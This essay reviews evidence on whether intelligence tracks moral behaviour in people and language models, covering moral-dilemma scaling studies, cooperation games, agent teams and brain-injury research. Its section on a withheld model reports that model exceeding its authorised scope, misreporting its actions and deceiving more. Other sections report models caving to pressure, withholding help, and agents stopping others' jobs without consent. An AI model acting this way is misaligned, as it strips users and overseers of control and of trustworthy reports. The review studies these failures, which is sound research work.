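A modest correlation between intelligence and generosity leaves room for many exceptions. If willingness to give follows a bell curve, and a man makes a recorded gift when his willingness exceeds a certain level, the Swedish figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between willingness and ability. Around 41% of men above the median in ability would then be below the median in willingness to give. The figures show that a fairly clever person need not be generous, but not that a brilliant one could lack all concern for others. The tax records can't identify such a person, since a man who gives nothing to charity may still love his children.

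Whether intelligence and morality are statistically unrelated depends on how morality is defined. Moral understanding, as adults and adolescents show it on abstract tests, probably correlates positively with intelligence, though the tests exaggerate the correlation. Prosocial behaviour of the kind that governments record has a modest positive correlation with intelligence. The evidence on moral motivation is poorer because it relies on self-reports, but most of the correlations are close to zero. This is roughly what one would expect if intelligence mainly helped people to understand moral questions and carry out good intentions, and had little effect on whether they had them.

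The correlations are weakest as evidence about mechanism. A positive correlation may come from a shared upbringing, as part of the Swedish one seems to. A zero correlation would not show that the mechanisms are separate, either. Intelligence might make some people more sympathetic, because they can imagine a stranger's life, and others more exploitative, because they can see how to profit from the stranger. If the two effects were equally strong, a survey would find no correlation, even though intelligence had changed how nearly everyone treated other people.

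## Capability and moral judgement across language models

Researchers make a similar comparison among language models by asking many models the same moral questions and checking whether the more capable ones answer better. The results depend on the questions and on what counts as a better answer.

### Larger models answer more like people

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, players choose who will die when a driverless car crashes. They might choose between two elderly passengers and three children crossing against the lights. Players from 233 countries and territories made 40 million such choices. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of these dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models. Some of the configurations were different versions of one model, or the same model with extended reasoning switched on and off.

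The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the victims' age, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much changing it alone would alter the chance of being spared. If a model spared the young in 60% of cases and the elderly in 40%, the effect of age would be 0.2. Each model therefore has nine numbers, m₁ to m₉, to compare with the human players' nine, h₁ to h₉. Its distance from human answers is

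D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

A model that gave every factor the same weight as the average player would have a distance of zero.

Larger models came closer to this. Takemoto measured size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and used published estimates where companies keep the figure secret. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, and distance was roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10. On this trend, the distance is about a fifth smaller for a model ten times as large. The largest model had about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the trend reduces the distance by a little more than half over the whole range.

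Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, came closer to the human answers than other models of the same size. The advantage was greatest for small models. Takemoto's fitted figures imply that the distance from the human answers was about 30% shorter for a reasoning model with a billion parameters than for other models of that size, but only about 9% shorter at 100 billion parameters.

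A model can answer more like people without answering more morally. The human players showed some preference for sparing people of high status over people of low status, and fit people over large ones. A model without these preferences would score worse than one that shared them. Most of the players lived in Western countries, and Takemoto does not present their average as a universal moral standard.

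The result is still decent evidence about one part of moral understanding, which is knowing what people tend to approve of. This knowledge should improve with size, because language models learn by predicting human writing, and a better predictor should be better at reproducing typical human answers. But the result is not evidence of moral motivation. Ray, the pension fraudster, could also guess how most people would answer, and a model gives up nothing by choosing the popular answer to a hypothetical dilemma.

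### Keeping to an answer under pressure

A model that gives a good answer may abandon it when someone objects. Kim and Flanigan tested this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) on nine models, most of them small or a few generations old. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. Each model answered every question first without a note, and then many more times with a note claiming that experts, or other respondents, favoured one of the options. The notes gave no reasons, and their wording ranged from mild to emphatic. The rates below are for the most emphatic wording.

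Kim and Flanigan then counted how often a model abandoned an answer that matched the test's answer key when the note favoured the other option. They measured capability by accuracy on the factual questions. More capable models abandoned fewer correct factual answers (a correlation of −0.78), but capability had almost no correlation with how often models abandoned correct moral answers (+0.03). GPT-4o, the most capable of the nine models, abandoned 6% of its correct factual answers and 13% of its correct moral ones.

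This is weak evidence that capability helps a model hold on to facts but not to moral judgements, because the models averaged only 50.3% on the moral questions before any pressure, about what they would have scored by chance. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, and the smallest model had the highest score, 53.4%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, about half will match it by chance, and there is no reason to expect a more capable model to defend those answers more firmly than the rest.

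The same problem affects the main finding, that models followed misleading and helpful notes equally often on moral questions, about 37% of the time. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. But we would also expect equal rates if the key divided the answers at random. The pattern persisted when they looked only at questions on which most of the models agreed, but models can agree on answers unrelated to the key. The moral questions include everyday cases of right and wrong, on which GPT-4o should do much better than chance, so the researchers may have introduced errors when they turned the questions into pairs of options.

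Nine models is also a small sample, so a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.68. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether moral steadiness is related to capability.

Another of its results doesn't depend on the key. When Kim and Flanigan asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer, the models yielded to the note more often. On moral questions, the rate rose from 37% to 51%, whichever answer the note favoured. In about four-fifths of the moral cases they examined, the models used the note's claim in their reasoning. For example, one model argued that staying up late to help a boss is morally acceptable because it is common. Asking for reasoning did not make these models more independent, but none of them was a recent reasoning model and the instructions allowed very little room for reasoning.

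### Models that write like moral philosophers

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning to 13 models. They collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's own dilemma about stealing a drug, and used other language models to assign the stages.

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers. Kasat and colleagues estimate that people usually give about 20% of their answers at these stages and around half at Stage 4, which appeals to law and order. Larger models scored higher, but size explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Scores had little room to rise with size, because even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17 out of 6.

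Measured by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, a model that can run on a good home computer reasons more maturely than most adults. Kasat and colleagues think it has only learned to sound mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Developers train models to give answers that people find ethically sound, and people like answers that mention rights, dignity and fairness. The researchers admit that their argument may be circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages are defined by much the same language.

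They partially check this with one of the 13 models, Qwen3-30B Coder, which specialises in programming and probably received less training of this kind. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, as they expected. They also report that it scored lower on Kohlberg's scale than comparable general models, but their table does not support this. It averaged 5.33, compared with 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size from the same company.

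Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave reasons typical of Stages 5 and 6 for choices that seemed to belong to Stages 3 and 4. A gap between stated reasons and choices would be good evidence that the reasons did not produce the choices. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so it is hard to say what would place a choice by itself at Stage 3 or 4.

Even allowing for these objections, nearly all current models use the language of high moral principle, whatever their size. Such language is therefore weak evidence of a model's abilities, and even weaker evidence of how it will act.

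### Reasoning and truthfulness

The correlation between capability and good answers can also be negative. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 models' scores on two tests. In HellaSwag, which Amin uses to measure reasoning, models choose the sensible continuation of a short passage. TruthfulQA contains questions that people may get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds.

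In the Pythia family, eight models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, reasoning and truthfulness scores had a correlation of −0.989, meaning the models that reasoned better were less truthful. Among larger models from several other families, the correlation was above 0.78. The size at which the correlation became positive varied from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. In two families whose developers had chosen the training text with special care, the correlation was never negative.

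The correlation of −0.989 is less striking than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily with size will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 across a single model family. A growing child's height and hours of sleep would show the same pattern, although being taller does not cause children to sleep less. Amin suggests that a narrow final stage in small models forces the two abilities to compete. A simpler possibility is that very small models have not learned popular errors, medium-sized models have, and large models have also learned the corrections.

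TruthfulQA also doesn't measure lying, since a model that repeats a myth about watermelon seeds may have just picked it up, as many honest people have. Amin reports that the positive relationship continues among the most advanced models, but the evidence is a correlation of 0.72 between tests of programming and science, neither of which measures truthfulness. Amin's study does show that a correlation found among models of one size may not hold at another, so it isn't safe to extend Takemoto's trend to much larger models.

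### Capable models also get the most safety training

Developers commonly shape a model's answers by having people rate samples, then training the model to give more of the kinds they prefer. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can usually also afford the most training of this sort. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has a section on "Alignment Values Training", followed by tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users.

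A correlation between capability and moral judgement may therefore result from developers' choices about safety training. Suppose that capability correlates at 0.7 with the amount of safety training, and that safety training correlates at 0.8 with scores on a moral test. Even if capability had no effect of its own, it would correlate with the moral scores at 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, think that such choices largely explain the observed correlation. They point out that a highly capable model that never had safety training, or has had it removed, does not show the same moral alignment.

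Takemoto's study is open to this objection because it mostly used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and chat. Models without that training often give unusable answers. However, Takemoto allowed for differences between families of models, and the trend towards human answers appeared within each family. A developer probably trains the large and small members of a family in similar ways, so this suggests that size itself makes some difference.

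Larger models may give better moral answers only because they learn more thoroughly whatever their developers teach them. If so, greater capability should also make models better at giving immoral answers when they are trained to do so. Experiments that retrain one model with different values can settle this, but comparisons of finished models cannot.

Amin's study avoids part of the problem by using base models, which have had no safety training. The more capable models still sometimes gave more truthful answers. But the study tested whether models endorsed myths and did not test moral judgement, and the careful selection of training text, which seemed to help, is a developer's choice just as safety training is.

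Developers also affect the correlation by choosing which models to release. A company that withholds capable but badly behaved models distorts any study of released ones, much as teachers can distort studies of gifted children by choosing the pupils.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done. *Scrapping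 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

The more capable model behaved worse, even though both models came from the same company within weeks of each other. This case is enough to show that a more capable model need not behave better, but not how common such cases are. The evidence is also OpenAI's account of its own tests.

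The two changes may have had a common cause. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps with almost any goal, but an assistant that keeps looking for a way round obstacles will sometimes treat a missing permission as one of them. If persistence both improved the model's capability and worsened its conduct, the case is evidence against the idea that the two are unrelated.

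The model's motivation is harder to judge from this case. A model that exceeds its authority in order to finish a user's task might be compared to Joan, the food bank volunteer, who means well but oversteps. Good intentions less easily excuse misreporting its actions afterwards, though training that rewards apparent success could produce such misreporting without any wish to harm anyone. The tests don't suggest that the model failed to understand the rules, and it could have explained why an assistant should not lie about its work.

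OpenAI did not have to give up capability for long. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models in the series. The company evidently thought it could make a capable model behave acceptably, but it had to work on behaviour as well as capability.

### What people infer from a clever machine

Myers and Everett wanted to know whether ordinary people expect intelligent machines to be moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain. In several, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each began with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a breakthrough pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning.

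In the later studies, the researchers told participants to count only instrumental capacity, the ability to achieve goals, as intelligence. They asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence was roughly moral understanding, including the ability to predict which actions would turn out badly. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

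Participants expected both competence and motivation to rise with intelligence. The effect on competence was larger, as one would expect, since a better planner should also be better at predicting harm. The breakthrough raised expected motivation about twice as much for OmegaAI (standardised effect 1.07) as for Tom (0.56). Participants also trusted the improved OmegaAI more, while their trust in Tom hardly changed. In the last study, which asked directly what the breakthrough would change, participants again expected more moral motivation from both OmegaAI and Tom.

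In that last study, participants also expected the breakthrough to make both Tom and OmegaAI more dangerous, so they were not simply optimistic. Some of the effect on motivation may arise because a very stupid AI seems incapable of wanting anything. Making it clever would then seem to give it motives of every kind, but the questions about motivation covered only good ones. Participants were also judging invented characters from a few lines of text, and they may treat a real system differently.

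Still, the inference is risky, even if cleverer models do behave better on average. Ray's customers make a similar inference when they trust him because he knows so much about pensions. Most people who know a lot about pensions are honest, partly because employers and regulators remove many who are not. Expertise is therefore a fair sign of honesty where those checks work, but it does not make people honest, and it is misleading about anyone who has got past the checks.

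Safety training and decisions about release provide much of that checking for AI systems. A company under pressure from competitors might weaken both, or someone might remove the safety training from a model that anyone can download. The model would seem as clever as before, so people would trust it just as much. Even with the checks in place, there would be exceptions. If the formula for correlated traits applies, a correlation as strong as Takemoto's would leave nearly a quarter of the larger half of models further from human answers than the median model. Misjudging a highly capable model is also likely to have worse consequences, because the model can do more harm.

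People also infer more than the evidence supports. Takemoto's correlation concerns judgements about imaginary crashes, which reflect moral understanding at most, whereas Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent machine to care more about others. Myers and Everett worry that this belief could undermine itself, because voters and governments who think intelligence makes machines safe will have less reason to demand the safety work that currently makes the belief roughly true.

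## Cooperation games with people and language models

Unlike questions about imaginary crashes, economic games put a price on helping, though for a model the price is only points. In one version of the public goods game, four players each hold 20 units and decide privately how many to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them paid. A player who pays in c₁ units while the others pay c₂, c₃ and c₄ ends with

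20 − c₁ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄),

because 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4. Each unit therefore returns 0.4 to its giver, who loses 0.6, and brings the other three players 1.2 between them.

Each player ends with 32 units if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. But a player who keeps his 20 while the other three give everything ends with 44, and a player who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 8. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 more units by giving nothing than by giving all 20.

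Joan, the food bank volunteer, might give her 20 units because the other players would gain 24. Ray, the pension fraudster, would give only if he expected to profit later. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) calls cooperation "pure" when it has too few future consequences to be in the player's own interest, and "strategic" when it can maximize the player's payoff.

Repeating the game can make giving pay. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that everyone gives everything until someone fails to, after which nobody gives again. A player who always gives expects 32 units a round. A player who keeps his money gets 44 in that round and 20 in every later one. Giving is at least as profitable if

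32/(1 − p) ≥ 44 + 20p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. When p is 3/4, the game lasts four rounds on average, and the player who gives expects 128 units against 104 for the one who doesn't. When p is 1/4, he expects about 43 against 51. Ray could do this calculation as well as anyone. Foresight alone would make him cooperate in the longer game, provided he expected the other players to respond as described.

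### Whether thinking makes people selfish

If generosity is an impulse that calculation holds back, people should give less when they have more chance to think. To test this, researchers limit some players' ability to deliberate, for example by making them decide quickly or remember a seven-digit number while they decide. Rand combined 67 studies of cooperation games with 17,647 participants. He found 17.3% more pure cooperation when the experiment favoured intuition over deliberation, but no significant difference in strategic cooperation.

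Rand had predicted this. He theorised that people intuitively do what usually benefits them, while deliberation leads them to do what benefits them in the present situation. Most people deal with the same colleagues and neighbours repeatedly, so they usually benefit from helping, and they may carry the habit into a game with a stranger until they stop to think. If so, deliberation corrects a misapplied habit, and the result does not show that deliberating makes people care less about others.

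The effect on pure cooperation has not replicated reliably. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues reported results from 21 laboratories that repeated one of the best-known experiments, in which players gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds. Average contributions from all players told to hurry and all those told to wait differed by less than half a percentage point. About two-thirds of the players told to hurry missed the deadline. Excluding everyone who broke the time rules produced a difference of about ten points, but people who manage to decide quickly may differ from those who don't in other ways, including generosity.

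Studies of simple giving also show no consistent effect of intuition. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided real money between themselves and another participant or a charity. Encouraging intuition made people more selfish in 57% of the experiments and more generous in 43%. Only 13 of the 60 results differed clearly from zero, eight towards selfishness and five towards generosity. The average effect was −0.015 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.070 to 0.041.

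Opposite effects in different people could cancel out, so Fromell and colleagues checked whether gender, the sum at stake or the type of participant explained the variation. None did, though there was mixed evidence that the effect depended on whether the game involved giving money or taking it. Under Rand's theory, deliberation should reduce gifts to a passive stranger, since they earn nothing back. But on present evidence, a little extra time to think has no dependable effect on generosity. Perhaps deliberation matters more in joint projects, where it can change what players expect of each other. These experiments also vary how much people think rather than how well they can think.

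### Intelligent groups in repeated games

Intelligence has a clearer effect when the same players play each other repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. According to the blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015), 130 people took a test of reasoning about patterns, and the economists divided them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups without telling them the basis for the division. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

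In an earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the more and less intelligent groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. When the game was less likely to continue, intelligence made no difference.

This looks like foresight, because if the intelligent players had cooperated out of kindness, we would expect them to cooperate more from the start and to keep cooperating when they had less to gain in the future. The published version adds that intelligence mattered most when a short-run gain would bring a long-run loss. The economists also grouped people by agreeableness, the trait closest to concern for others, but its effect on cooperation was temporary.

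An older study, *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008), points the same way. It combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. In an Econlib article, Jones explains that he also recorded whether each college was private and whether the students played for cash. The result held up under his checks, but he had only college averages, not the players' own scores. Students at selective colleges may differ from other students in many ways besides intelligence, such as how well they know each other.

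Intelligent players also seem to cooperate less when they doubt that their partner will see the benefit of cooperating. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent trusted less able partners less. Learning that a partner is less intelligent gives someone who cooperates out of concern little reason to stop, but it gives someone who cooperates as an investment a good reason, because a partner who can't see the long-run benefit may not return the favour. The investment motive also fits Kanazawa and Fontaine's one-shot game, in which the more intelligent players defected more.

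Instrumental capacity can therefore produce prosocial behaviour without moral motivation. A calculating player's partners are better off, at least while the game lasts. The intelligent players may still have cared about others, but their cooperation did not depend on it.

### Reasoning models as players

Two studies in 2025 compared ordinary language models with reasoning models in similar games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested eight models from four companies, running each model 100 times per game. In their public goods game, four players each had 100 points and could contribute either all of them or none. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four players, so each point contributed returned half a point to its giver.

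| Company | Ordinary model | Cooperation | Reasoning model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

The reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, though the gap was smaller. For example, GPT-4o gave away 50% of its points on average and o1 gave 42%.

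Two models may differ in much besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it chose. Requiring 15 steps of reasoning lowered its cooperation rate from 96% to 33%, and asking it to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by more than half. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 was mostly selfish even without reasoning at length.

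Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned an average of 3,932 points. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and averaged 740 points. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o then cooperated less, though o1 cooperated somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50%.

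It's doubtful that o1 showed more instrumental capacity than GPT-4o here. Its choice was correct for a single round, but it did poorly over ten, much like the less intelligent groups in the experiment by Proto and colleagues. The prompt said that future interactions were uncertain, so its choice was somewhat excusable at first, but after each round o1 learned that it would play again with the same group.

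In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier was again 1.6. The copies first chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine each other and a group without that option. Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People had averaged 18.3 in the experiment the game was based on.

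The reasoning model o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the ordinary models never contributed that little. The reason given in its output was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without fines. The outputs of the most cooperative models cited the good of the group far more often. These models also sustained cooperation mainly through rewards, whereas people had relied more on fines.

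Models that reasoned more did not always give less. When the researchers ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three increasing levels of effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. They ran the highest level only once, so the rise may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish.

### Later models and the last round

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three later reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other 2. The models' partners followed fixed scripts. Some were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, while others cooperated only enough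 to keep the model cooperating.

All three models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% to 57% for the three older, ordinary models in the same study. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They showed no sign of the collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado found among reasoning models in single-round games, but cooperation can be strategic in a game of 20 rounds.

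The three models cooperated at similar rates overall but differed in the last round. Players can't be rewarded later for cooperating in that round, so any cooperation there is pure. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, while GPT-5.2 always defected, as Ray would. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise only sometimes.

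*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The models had fairly similar strategic skills, with scores on coordination games, for example, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

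Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% over successive generations of Google's Flash models. If greater capability by itself made models more or less cooperative, the two series should have moved in the same direction. Larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones from the same company, though. For example, Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%.

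The overall cooperation rates are not quite comparable, because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies while the others also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its partners do. But differences in partners can't explain the whole range, because after a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

Affonso also found large differences in the last of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10–20% for people in such experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply the argument for defecting at the end. The Gemini result also differs from that of de Melo and colleagues, who told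 the models about their partners' reputations. Last-round behaviour is therefore evidence about a model in one setting, and may not reveal a fixed motive.

### Textbook answers and imitation

A model that makes a selfish move may only be giving the correct answer to a textbook problem. Li and Shirado's prompts listed the payoffs but gave the models no goal, and a student who saw such a question in an economics exam would be right to answer "defect". A reasoning model trained on many problems with definite answers might treat the game the same way. *Cooperative smarts* notes that in some sessions of the experiment on intelligent groups, nobody had taken a class in game theory. However, researchers can't find a large language model that has read nothing about game theory.

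When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented their game as a story, o1-mini still mostly defected. So the standard wording was not the only cause of the defection, though a story with payoffs can also look like an exercise.

A language model's generous move may only be imitation, and so may its talk of high moral principle. One way to check is to change the effect of a gift. The table applies this test to the four-player game for a selfish player, a player who cares a good deal about the others, and one who has only learned that giving sounds nice.

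| Multiplier | Return to the giver per unit | Return to the other three | Selfish player | Caring player | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | Gives | Gives | Gives |

Most experiments use only games like those in the middle row, which cannot distinguish concern from imitation, but there is some evidence from the other two rows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models' contributions could stay the same even when the public good returned nothing, as an imitator's would. De Melo and colleagues included a control game like those in the bottom row, in which cooperating is best for both players. The three older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, and often tried to match a partner's defection even though this hurt both players. The three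 newer models always cooperated.

GPT-4o did not reliably identify what its moves would achieve, so its choices are weak evidence of either concern or selfishness. The newer models' choices are better evidence because these models at least responded correctly to the payoffs.

Other results suggest a mixture of calculation and habit. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models cooperated more as the multiplier rose from 1.1 to 2.9, which pure imitation would not explain. But their cooperation often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, though translation does not change the payoffs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost 100% of the time when it did not reason explicitly, regardless of how much of the game's history it could see. In a different game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated between 7% and 54% of the time, depending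 on how much history it could see.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the usual conflict between self-interest and helping others. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Sending it neither raised nor lowered the sender's own revenue, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. Yet o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect play would allow, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was only 0.16.

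The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate skill from willingness. Performance depended on asking for the right information and finishing tasks when software answered every request, and on sending others what they needed when software made every request.

| Model | Score when software answered requests | Score when software made requests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95% | 15% |
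| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved like Joan, who is willing but disorganised, while o3 behaved like Ray, but withheld help even when it had nothing to gain by doing so. This is a double dissociation, so a single ability cannot explain both results.

But the second test may have measured more than willingness. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but when software made the requests, its score fell from 50% to 17%. The automatic requests seem to have disrupted it in some other way, and they may have disrupted o3 too. In ordinary play, o3 answered 60% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66%, a much smaller difference. Still, models that withheld information often wrote in their private notes that they had decided to, and a small payment for sharing improved their performance. Both findings support the researchers' interpretation, so unwillingness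 probably explains part of the failure, though how much is unclear.

### Teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine on practical tasks. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

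Teams of agents generally did worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With the two least capable models, the gap was only about 1 and 5 points. But in a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The effect of working in a team therefore showed no clear trend with capability.

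The team and the single agent ran the same model, so training cannot explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving every agent a written safety specification made teams behave largely as a single agent did. The study covered only Claude models.

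A model that would protect patients when working alone may fail to do so in a team, so testing one agent is a poor guide to what many copies of it will do together. People are also less likely to help when others could, but nobody takes this to mean that they don't understand why help is needed.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents running Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the most valuable possible set of jobs, while a single agent serving everyone completed 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

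Agents running GPT and Qwen models often shut down or cut back other people's jobs without consent, about 4 to 7 times per run, while those running Claude Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. If prosocial behaviour means benefiting others overall, the interfering agents may have done better, although the people whose jobs they stopped could reasonably object.

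In another setting, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. Teams running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a visit that day, to act on information from other callers, and to book the appointment before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95%. The model was the same, so the earlier failures were not due to a lack of ability, and they are only weak evidence that the agents were indifferent to the patients.

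## Brain injuries that change concern for others

Strokes, tumours and accidents that damage the brain sometimes come close to removing a person's concern for others, which lets researchers see which abilities remain. Researchers who run economic games can change the payoffs or the instructions, but they cannot remove a player's concern for others.

Brain imaging alone can show that a region becomes more active when someone helps a stranger, but not that helping depends on the region. Similarly, a speedometer needle rises when a car speeds up, but the car can still drive if the speedometer breaks. If people who have lost the region help less, the region probably contributes to helping. But brain injuries do not occur at random, and any serious injury can change a person's mood, health and circumstances. Researchers therefore compare patients injured in one part of the brain with patients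 injured elsewhere.

Much of this work concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead's lower midline. Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011) explain in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* that adults with damage there typically score normally on standard tests of language, memory and intelligence, but become self-centred, tactless and lacking in empathy. They also become impulsive and make poor decisions, so the injury may harm more than their concern for others.

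### Working for a stranger

Most earlier studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex included fewer than ten people. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested 25 patients with damage to this region, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Most of the injuries came from bleeding around the brain at least two years earlier. The groups were similar in age, apathy and cognitive ability. The researchers measured cognitive ability by timing how fast people connected numbers and letters in order on paper.

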